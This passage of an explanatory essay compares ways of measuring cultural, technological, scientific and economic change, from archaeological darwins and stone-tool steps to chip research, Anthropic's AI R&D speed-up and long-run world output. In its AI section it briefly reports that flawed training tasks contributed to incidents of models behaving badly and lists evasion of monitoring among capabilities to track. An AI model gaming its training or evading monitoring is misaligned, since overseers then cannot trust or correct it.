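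This analysis is probably the source of Boyd and colleagues' figure that culture changes traits about fifty times faster than genes do. The fitted difference between the lines is 3.91 in natural logarithms, a factor of 50. However, that difference applies at an interval of a million years, far longer than any in the archaeological data. At one year, the same coefficients give a factor of about 35. The coefficients also look unreliable. Perreault's table lists the difference in slopes as 0.026 with a standard error of 0.15 and marks it as highly significant, which is impossible, so at least one of the numbers must be a misprint.

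### Pop songs and moths

A team including Ben Lambert and the evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi reached a different result in 2020 by studying modern culture instead of archaeological finds. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they analysed 17,094 songs from the American charts of 1960 to 2010, 2,210 car models, 2,203 novels from 1840 to 1890 and 170,577 clinical articles in the British Medical Journal. They tracked traits such as loud guitars in songs, engine power in cars and the share of a novel devoted to the English aristocracy. They compared these with long-term studies of wild animals, including Darwin's finches, the scarlet tiger moth and a snail.

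The cultural traits changed about as fast as the animal traits did. Leroi attributes this to audiences liking what is familiar with a little novelty. Guitar rock goes out of fashion and comes back, so music can change a lot in a few years but little over fifty years.

By Perreault's lines, technologies would change about three times as fast as animals over 50 years. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different objects and different animals. Biologists had chosen the animals in the 2020 study hoping to watch them evolve, whereas nobody had chosen the songs or novels for how fast they changed. The team thought the animals were close to the upper limit for organic change.

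In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology* (2020), Perreault objected that the animals had generations of about a year. He thought culture's rate of evolution should be compared with that of a species that breeds as slowly as people do. Leroi agreed that even the slowest of the cultural objects evolves faster than human biology. He defended the comparison with moths by arguing that songs have generations too. If a song's offspring are the songs it inspires, a year is a reasonable estimate of the time needed to write, produce and release them.

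Perreault's time scale is the right one for asking what culture does for people, who have to adapt to a changing climate with either their genes or their tools. Leroi's is better for asking whether songs and moths change in similar ways, but its one-year generation is an estimate for songs only, and there is no obvious generation length for a clinical article or a car.

Leroi also said that computers, for which the team had no suitable data, would almost certainly evolve very fast compared with living things. A rough calculation supports him. The number of transistors on a leading chip doubled about every two years for decades, a rate of about 350,000 darwins. Perreault's line for technologies gives about 2,100 darwins over 50 years, so chips changed roughly 170 times faster. Part of this difference comes from counting transistors instead of measuring their lengths. Halving a transistor's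 width and length fits four times as many in the same area, so on a chip of fixed size the lengths changed at only half the rate of the count.

### Change and improvement

Although more transistors generally make a better computer, a longer arrowhead may or may not be a better one. Perreault's rates are absolute values, so they don't distinguish arrowheads getting longer from arrowheads getting shorter, or inventions from fashions. He points out that useful traits are hard to separate from neutral ones, so he compares large samples that mix the two. His rates therefore measure how fast artefacts changed for any reason, including chance. A change that spread by luck counts in full in darwins, but would add no bits under Kimura's measure.

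Strong selection can also produce a rate of zero. If it removes every finch whose beak is too long or too short, the average beak length stays the same. Perreault mentions that Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. This low rate of change is equally consistent with a design that could hardly be improved and a tradition that no one questioned.

Some artefacts may be in the data because they changed steadily. Archaeologists date sites by the thickness of window glass and the size of the hole in clay pipes, which works only if these measurements keep rising or keep falling over time. If such traits are over-represented, the typical artefact changed more slowly than those in the sample.

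Rates of trait change tend to leave out the largest improvements. Archaeologists can track the length of arrowheads until people switch to guns, but they can't give a rate in darwins for the switch, because no measurement means the same thing for an arrowhead and a bullet. The car study covered fossil-fuel models sold from 1950 onwards, so it began after the invention of the combustion engine and left out electric motors. The behavioural scientist Thomas Talhelm, who wasn't involved in the study, told Scientific American that the answer may depend entirely on what one counts as evolution or as a breakthrough.

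A trait's rate of change can be treated as a rate of improvement only if we know which direction is better and whether the trait kept moving that way. Crops come close to meeting these conditions, because farmers wanted particular changes in plants that also evolved in the wild. Nilsson and Pelger's eye model meets both by design, since every step in it sharpens vision. Its change of 0.005% per generation is 50 darwins for an animal that breeds yearly, far below the 14,707 that Perreault's line gives for animals over one year. But the model sustains this rate for 364,000 years, and over an interval that long the same line gives only about 0.6 darwins. The eye would have to change about 90 times as fast as a typical animal trait does over such a period, which is possible only if selection keeps favoring change in the same direction.

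## Counting inventions and measuring the progress of science

A count of inventions can include the switch from arrows to guns, because the bow and the gun are separate inventions. Rates in darwins leave this switch out. To calculate a speed from a count of inventions, a historian needs a definition of a single invention, a record that misses few inventions, and a population size to divide by.

The number of inventions depends on what counts as a single invention. The steam engine is one invention, or dozens if the separate condenser, the governor and every improved valve also count. Anyone who counts the parts of modern machines separately but treats ancient machines as wholes will find that invention has sped up, whether or not it has.

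Wood, hide and rope rot, so the record for most of prehistory is stone, and even the date of the first stone tool depends on single finds. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates when toolmaking began from the gaps between the dates of known sites. Sites of the Oldowan, the earliest widespread type of stone tool, give an estimate of 3.15 to 3.44 million years ago. Adding the tools from one Kenyan site, Lomekwi 3, moves the estimate to 3.89 million years ago, well before any stone tool yet found.

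A long gap in the record might also mean that people lost an invention and later reinvented it, so that it should count as two inventions. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for such gaps between dated Oldowan sites in Africa and found none long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost the skill.

Dividing by population can reverse a trend. Suppose a history book lists 100 inventions for a century with a billion people and 400 for a century with 8 billion. The count has quadrupled, but the rate per person has halved. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Jonathan Huebner (2005) did this calculation for the roughly 7,200 events in a history of science and technology and found that the rate per person peaked in 1873. The total better measures how fast humanity's stock of designs grew, while the rate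 per person better measures how inventive people were. Both depend on which events the book's compilers chose.

### Steps in making a stone tool

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps that went into making a tool, so they didn't have to decide what an invention is. A step is a distinct action that contributes something to the finished form, such as preparing the edge of a stone before striking it. They compared 62 ways of making stone tools from 57 sites.

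Paige and Perreault estimated what an individual can do without inherited know-how from the tools of other primates, experiments with people who had never made a stone tool, and experiments in which flakes were knocked off at random. The methods in this baseline took 1 to 6 steps. Archaeological methods older than 1.8 million years were within that range. Methods from between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago took 4 to 7 steps, and later ones took 5 to 18. They conclude that by about 600,000 years ago people depended on techniques that no one could have worked out alone.

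The longest method therefore gained 11 steps in about 600,000 years, or one every 55,000 years on average. Over the previous 1.2 million years, the longest method had reached only one step beyond the baseline. But the longest method tends to be longer in a larger collection, and recent sites are easier to find, so some of the rise could come from having more tools from recent periods.

The count covers only stone tools, but ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) mentions other technologies from the same period, including controlled fire and structures built from logs shaped with blades fixed to handles. The count also treats all steps as equal and more steps as progress. If a toolmaker finds a way to make the same blade in 5 steps instead of 10, the method has improved but the count falls.

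The amount of growth we measure depends on what we count. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* compares Oldowan flaking with a later technique, Late Acheulean flaking, in which the maker also prepares the striking surface. A successful strike depends on three elements in the older technique and four in the later one, an increase of a third. The number of levels of actions nested inside one another rises from four to six, an increase of half.

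### How a set of tools grows and collapses

In *Evolution in leaps*, Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015) modelled the number of tools a population knows. Occasionally someone makes a "lucky leap", inventing a tool that does not build on any existing one. Larger populations make these leaps more often. Each leap quickly leads to related tools, as a boat would lead to paddles and anchors. People also combine old tools into new ones, and they forget some tools. The number of tools can therefore stay level for a long time and then jump, without people becoming any cleverer.

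Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. In a population of 500, each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a lucky leap, so one comes along every 200 years. Each leap brings five related tools with it, which makes an average gain of 0.03 tools per year. If each tool has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being lost, the number settles at

0.03 / 0.001 = 30 tools

A population of 250 would settle at 15 tools. If an epidemic kills the only people who know how to make ten of the 30 tools, the population loses all ten at once. At these rates, it would take about 700 years to make up half of the loss. The model also includes climate changes that make a whole group of tools useless, so people stop making them.

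An archaeologist who finds 20 kinds of tool cannot tell from the number alone whether the makers were a small population with its usual number of tools or a larger one recovering from a disaster. Researchers also dispute the link between population size and technology. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* repeats earlier models of this link but defines complexity by how much the parts of a technique depend on each other, which makes population size matter much less.

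### Lists of milestones

Some writers have tried to put natural selection, culture and science on one scale by listing milestones from the origin of life, or earlier, to the present. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil combined fifteen such lists, including ones from an encyclopedia and a museum. He plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, on logarithmic axes. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps shrink from hundreds of millions of years to decades. Kurzweil took the agreement between the lists as evidence that the acceleration was real.

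A compiler's habits could produce the same line. Suppose that important events really occur at a constant rate, but the chance that a compiler includes one is inversely proportional to its age. The number of events on the list between ages t₁ and t₂ is then

n = c × ln(t₂ / t₁)

where c sets the length of the list. Every tenfold stretch of time gets the same number of events, and the gap between neighbouring events at age t is about t/c. With ten events per tenfold stretch, c is about 4.3. The gaps are then about 230 million years for events a billion years old, 2,300 years for events 10,000 years old, and 23 years for events a century old. This is a straight line on logarithmic axes, although nothing has accelerated.

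Compilers have good reasons to list recent events in more detail. The last century left newspapers, films and living witnesses, far more evidence than the few fossils that survive from the distant past. Readers also care more about recent distinctions. A list may give one entry to the Cambrian explosion, in which most of the main animal groups appeared, and one each to the telephone, radio and television. Fifteen compilers with these habits would agree with one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that the pattern is real.

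Comparing lists compiled at different dates could tell the two explanations apart. If compilers just leave out more events from the distant past, a list from the year 1000 would show history speeding up towards the year 1000. If the acceleration is real, the gaps between events would shrink towards the same date whenever the list was compiled. Kurzweil's fifteen lists are all modern, so they cannot settle the question.

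### Papers, patents and performance

Scientists leave a far better record than toolmakers, but counting their achievements has the same problem if someone has to choose which ones to count. The psychologist Harvey Lehman counted "outstanding contributions" in eleven fields, and the numbers began to rise at the start of the scientific revolution. *Complexity and technological evolution* describes this rise as unsurprising and argues that such growth does not show that technology has become more complex.

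Counting every paper avoids having to choose which discoveries to include. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021), in *Growth rates of modern science*, estimated that the number of scientific publications has grown by about 4.1% a year since the seventeenth century, doubling every 17 years. This measures publications rather than discoveries, so a scientist who splits one result into three papers adds three to the count instead of one.

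*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) uses citations to measure how disruptive papers are. A paper scores highly if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work. Across 45 million papers, the average score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science* (Holst and colleagues, 2024) attributes the fall to papers whose reference lists were missing from the database. A missing list automatically gives a paper the highest possible score, and missing lists are more common among older papers.

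Patents have the advantage that an examiner has judged each invention to be new. But the rules change. When American courts made it easier to patent software in the 1990s, companies could file more patents without inventing more.

A performance curve shows how well a technology does a particular job over time, so nobody has to decide what counts as an invention. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated that computing has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard. These factors correspond to 41 and 46 doublings, a much smaller relative difference.

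For crops, the choice of unit matters more. American corn yields stayed at about 26 bushels per acre from the 1860s to the mid-1930s, then rose by an average of roughly 1.8 bushels a year to about 180 today. That annual gain is 7% of the early yield but only 1% of the present one, so the percentage growth rate has fallen steeply even though the gain in bushels has been steady. Better seeds account for only part of the gain, because farmers also use much more fertilizer now.

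Performance curves work only for jobs that people wanted done throughout the period. A curve for the cost of a calculation can go back to clerks with pencils, but there is no such curve for knowing the structure of DNA.

### How many researchers progress takes

None of these measures takes account of how much effort the progress required. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided the one by the other:

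research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

Their best-known case is the number of transistors on a chip, which grew by about 35% a year. To estimate the effective number of researchers, they divided companies' spending on chip research by the wage of a highly skilled worker. That number was 18 times as high in 2014 as in 1971, so each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Research productivity therefore fell by nearly 7% a year, halving about every ten years.

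The first commercial microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Starting from that number, the same trend gives opposite results for percentage growth and for the number of transistors added:

| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in transistors per chip | 35% a year | 35% a year |
| Researchers, compared with 1971 | 1 | 18 |
| Growth per 1971's worth of researchers | 35% a year | 1.9% a year |
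| Transistors added per chip each year | 800 | 2.4 billion |
| Transistors added per researcher, compared with 1971 | 1 | about 165,000 |

Researchers therefore became 18 times less productive or 165,000 times more productive, depending on whether we count percentage or absolute gains. Bloom and colleagues use percentages because economists usually think of a new idea as raising output by some proportion. This seems reasonable for chips, where an improvement in manufacturing shrinks every transistor. It is less obvious for corn, where yields have risen by a fairly constant number of bushels.

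Crop research became less productive whichever unit is used to measure yield growth. By Bloom and colleagues' narrowest measure, research effort on corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009. Yield growth did not increase by anything close to that factor in either unit, so each researcher achieved less.

A count of patents can give the opposite result. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag, Liang and colleagues, 2025) followed the patents of American companies over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen, with little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents. The part of companies' growth unrelated to patents had weakened. A patent is a legal document and could have become easier to obtain, but the study is a reason not to treat falling research productivity as proof that scientists are running out of ideas.

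### AI research as the newest case

People did nearly all the work in chip research throughout the period Bloom and colleagues studied. AI companies now use their own models to do part of the research on new ones, so progress could speed up without more researchers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how far this had happened at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

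The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models gave 1.4, which METR says may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

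The result also depends on which models one includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's publicly released models could be read as one sudden jump with no lasting change of pace. Adding models that Anthropic used only internally made that reading untenable.

The ratio of 1.9 also depends on treating a ten-point rise as the same amount of progress anywhere on the index. Stretching the upper part of the scale would raise the ratio without changing the models' ranking, and converting the index to another unit could lower it.

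METR based its conclusion on the index and on other evidence. Its staff saw internal data on each stage of training, on computing power and on how much AI was speeding up the work, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The removed material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Readers can therefore see a figure with wide error bars, but they have to trust METR that the removed evidence supports it.

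METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the researchers were confident faster growth in computing power did not explain it, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The industry as a whole had also sped up earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies began releasing these models in late 2024, within METR's comparison period.

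Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used the kind of reasoning in Bloom and colleagues' work to ask how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress in AI comes from more computing power and from better methods, which get more out of each unit of computing. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration. For example, if each source used to supply half of the progress, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If methods used to supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

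Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so methods improve in proportion to the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times as much because easy ideas run out sooner when progress is faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

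On these assumptions, ten times as much labour only doubles the speed. In chips, an 18-fold increase in labour over 43 years did not increase the speed. But Cotra's figure comes from a model, not a measurement of labour, and a different balance between labour and experiments would change it a lot. If experiments mattered less, researchers would need less of a speed-up.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

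In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a simpler measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. AI companies would track how well their models predict text, partly so that they could agree on common limits to how fast models improve.

A language model reads part of a text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Suppose it gives the next four actual tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. In bits, its surprise at each one is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability, or 1, 2, 3 and 1. The average is 1.75 bits, and the perplexity is

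2^1.75 ≈ 3.4

On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among 3.4 equally likely options. The logarithm of that number is the log-perplexity. A lower log-perplexity means that the model predicts the text better and could store it in fewer bits, which is why Pachocki describes training as building a compressor.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 could compress a million tokens of the test data to about 1.43 million bits and the model at 0.76 to about 1.10 million.

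Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

The ratio of seven is much larger than METR's ratio of two, although the figures concern different companies. Part of the reason is that OpenAI's products kept improving during the slow period in its data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same log-perplexity, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. The improvement came from the later stages of training, which perplexity does not measure.

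The test material may also matter, because OpenAI measured its models on a small sample of its own code, and recent models train on more code. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Log-perplexity per token is also hard to compare between models that cut text into tokens differently. If one model cuts a passage into 30 tokens and another cuts it into 25, the second has to predict more text at each step and will have a higher log-perplexity per token, even if both predict the whole passage equally well. OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

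Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and called loss, another name for log-perplexity, an excellent research tool. But Kaplan objected to using it as the basis for a limit, because it misses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, lists the figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's index:

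| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Three models with almost the same log-perplexity differ by 22 points, and the one with the best log-perplexity ranks third in capability. A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure by changing their training so that the number looks worse but the model is no weaker. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was. Kaplan also argues that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese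 news report, describes Anthropic's evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents of models behaving badly.

Ivanov tested how much progress perplexity misses, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same log-perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall. So about half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) would have continued even if log-perplexity had stayed fixed. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which weakens the objection to OpenAI's use of code. The result may not apply to the leading companies' models, and a real limit on log-perplexity would give companies a stronger reason to improve the later stages of training.

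Kaplan would track log-perplexity along with how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR tried to estimate this speedup at Anthropic. Outsiders could check it only if companies published more of the underlying data or let independent auditors see it.

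## Growth in population and economic output

A performance curve tracks one task, such as computing or growing corn. Gross world product is the total value of the goods and services produced in the world in a year, so it covers every task that people pay for. Prices put these goods and services on one scale, so we can compare output in 1900 with output in 2000 even though the goods were different. Economists have extended this measure back a million years. Some interpret the result as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the last, and others as one continuous acceleration.

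### Output before there were accounts

Nobody measured the world economy's output until modern times, so De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, estimated it by multiplying the number of people by an estimate of their average income. The population figures, which the economist Michael Kremer assembled in 1993, rise from 125,000 people in 1,000,000 BC to 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 900 million in 1800.

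De Long derived the incomes from the same population figures. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly world population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. De Long assumed that the same relationship held earlier and used it to estimate each period's income from its population growth rate. The idea, which comes from Thomas Malthus, is that where people live close to subsistence, a little more food means that more children survive. The method gives an average income of $92 a year in 1,000,000 BC, $109 in AD 1 and $195 in 1800.

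De Long's method of inferring income from population growth can also produce a slump from population figures alone. Kremer's estimate of world population is 360 million in 1200, 1250 and 1300. Because population had stopped growing, De Long's estimate of income per person falls from $104 to $89, and world output falls by 14%. Roodman (2020) objects in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that the relationship comes from a time when incomes were pulling away from subsistence, and may not hold for the long era when they stayed near it. When De Long reprinted the estimates in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), he wrote that his thinking on a number of issues had changed.

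De Long's figures give these average growth rates:

| Period | Population growth per year | Output growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–10,000 BC | 0.00035% | 0.00035% |
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.0045% | 0.0065% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 0.058% | 0.063% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 0.12% | 0.11% |
| AD 1–1000 | 0.044% | 0.065% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.094% | 0.10% |
| 1500–1800 | 0.25% | 0.37% |
| 1800–1900 | 0.59% | 1.9% |
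| 1900–2000 | 1.4% | 3.7% |

Until about 1500 the two columns are nearly the same. Population growth accounts for almost 13 of the about 14 doublings of output between 1,000,000 BC and 1800, but fewer than three of the eight doublings since.

Two more of the eight come from an adjustment for new goods. About three-quarters of spending today goes on things that did not exist in 1800, so De Long multiplied the growth in income since then by four, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary. This adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth after 1800. Without it, world output doubled about every 18 years between 1950 and 2000 instead of every 15. Roodman points out that goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, so an adjustment that starts in 1800 exaggerates the break at that date.

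The population estimates are less solid than they look. De Long found that nearly all the long-run series agree, but warned that this does not show they are correct. Roodman explains that authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only one other serious attempt to estimate long-run output, by the economic historian Angus Maddison, who relied heavily on the same population atlas as Kremer for dates before 1500.

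However, errors in the population estimates matter less over long periods. If 2 million people were alive in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million, the population would have doubled four times since 1,000,000 BC instead of five. The estimated growth rate would fall by a fifth, which is small compared with the hundredfold differences in the table.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Robin Hanson replaced De Long's oldest population figures with newer ones reaching back to 2,000,000 BC and looked for a simple curve that fitted all 54 data points. He treated the world economy as the sum of several economies, each growing at its own constant rate. Two savings accounts behave the same way. If one holds $1,000 earning 1% a year and the other holds $1 earning 10%, their total grows at about 1% for decades. The small account overtakes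 the large one after 81 years, and the total's growth rate then approaches 10%.

Hanson fitted the data in two ways, with these doubling times:

| Growth mode | Doubling time, three-mode fit | Doubling time, four-term fit | Growth in output during the mode, three-mode fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years | about 190-fold |
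| Unnamed | none | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years | at least 590-fold |

In the three-mode fit, the farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. Hanson prefers this fit because the 58-year term in the other fit has no obvious meaning and seems only to smooth the industrial revolution.

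Getting rid of that term required a different way of combining the modes. If x and y are the sizes of the old and new economies, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. When a is large, the total is close to whichever economy is bigger, so the change from one growth rate to the other is abrupt. When a is close to 0, the change is very gradual. The fitted values of a are 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson suggests that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming.

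Because the change is gradual, the economy had not yet reached the 6.3-year doubling time. On this fit, industry becomes the larger part only in 2020, and output growth should have averaged a little over 5% a year from 2000 to 2019. By Roodman's figures, output doubled over those years, growing 3.7% a year. De Long's adjustment for new goods would raise this to about 4.4%, still below the prediction. The 15-year doubling time seems more accurate, and it implies that industry grew only about 60 times as fast as farming.

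The four-term fit also did better in a test that Hanson ran. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, while the three-mode fit predicted 22-fold. The actual increase was 37-fold. Hanson's best-known extrapolation, that a future mode might double output every two weeks or so, comes from the three-mode fit. The four-term fit gives doubling times anywhere from 18 days to four years.

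The hunting mode is the least certain. Its trend depends on three population figures: 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BC, half a million in about 750,000 BC and 4 million in 10,000 BC. Roodman notes that the 10,000 comes from genetic evidence about how many people left descendants, not how many were alive. The half million comes from a 1984 paper that multiplies an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre. Those numbers actually give 9.7 million, and the paper's author readily accepted that there was probably an error. Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor".

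### Brains in place of output

The animal era in that list is a still earlier mode, which Hanson measures by the size of the largest brain. Since the Cambrian, the mass of the heaviest animal has doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size about every 50 million. Hanson takes brain size to rise with the two-thirds power of body size, so the doublings per million years are

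1/50 + (2/3)/70 ≈ 1/34

The size of the largest brain doubled 16 times in 550 million years, or once every 34 million years. The hunting economy grew about 150 times as fast.

This comparison switches from brain size to population at the same point where growth speeds up. *The Singularity and economic history* (Hsu, 2011) quotes a later paper in which Hanson says that our ancestors' brains tripled in size while the number of people they could support grew from ten thousand to four million. If we keep measuring brain size, a tripling in two million years is one doubling every 1.3 million years, and the hunters' speed-up is about 27-fold instead of 150-fold. If we measure the largest brain on Earth, as Hanson does for animals, the growth of human brains has no effect on the measure, because sperm whales have much larger brains.

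Hanson acknowledges that brain growth is not obviously growth in world product. The justification is that an economy of human-like creatures had to wait for a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. But by that argument the evolution of hands, or of land animals, would be just as good a measure. The calculation also multiplies two record values, which may come from different animals. University of Reading's *Brain size riddle solved as humans exceed evolution trend* describes a study of about 1,500 species that found the largest animals do not have proportionally bigger brains.

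In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson suggested a growth mode before that of brains, in which the universe grew from soon after the big bang until the first animals appeared. He called the evidence for both modes very speculative.

### One continuous acceleration

The rival reading has no modes. Growth speeds up because the economy gets bigger, according to

growth rate = s × Y^B

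Here Y is the size of the population or economy, s is a constant and B is the scale effect. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes. If B is 1, doubling Y doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A population that doubles in 50 years then doubles again in 25 years, then in 12.5, and so on, and becomes infinite after 100 years.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted this equation to estimates of world population over nearly 2,000 years. Their scale effect was very close to 1, and the result was

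population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

which becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way.

The formula did well for a surprisingly long time. The actual figures below are Kremer's up to 1995 and United Nations estimates after that:

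| Year | Formula, in billions | Actual, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1995 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 |

Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date, population was still ahead of von Foerster's prediction. By then growth was already slowing. The average number of births per woman fell from 5.0 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. This would probably not have surprised von Foerster. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat", a thermostat for population.

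Kremer's 1993 paper gave the equation an economic explanation and tested it on a million years of population data. In this explanation, more people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea at no extra cost. Better techniques then produce more food, which supports more people. According to Roodman, Kremer's estimates of the scale effect were between about 1.0 and 1.2. The last step no longer held once birth rates fell and rich societies stopped turning extra output into extra children. But they can still spend that output on research, so economic growth could keep accelerating after population growth has stopped doing so. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plotted De Long's series and found that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy.

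Roodman's paper, written in June 2020 and posted to a preprint server in May 2026, fits the equation to output after adding a constant for gradual losses, such as forgotten knowledge, and random shocks, such as epidemics. With these additions, Roodman can simulate many alternative histories and see how unusual the real one was. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates a scale effect of 0.55, which means that each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the last. In half of the simulated futures, output becomes infinite by 2047, with a standard error of eight years.

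Roodman reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard theory assumes, and he does not expect infinite output. In one version of the theory, in which production uses up natural resources, output rises rapidly and then collapses to zero.

Large errors in the ancient data would change the projected date of infinite output only slightly. Lowering the oldest output figures by almost two-thirds moves it to 2050, and raising them almost threefold moves it to 2043. Recent data cast more doubt on the date, because growth since 1960 has fallen further and further below the model's predictions. If we ignore losses and shocks, the equation reaches infinity after 1/(B × g) years, where B is the scale effect and g is the current growth rate. With a scale effect of 0.55 and the actual growth rate of 3.7% a year, that is about 49 years after 2019, or roughly 2068.

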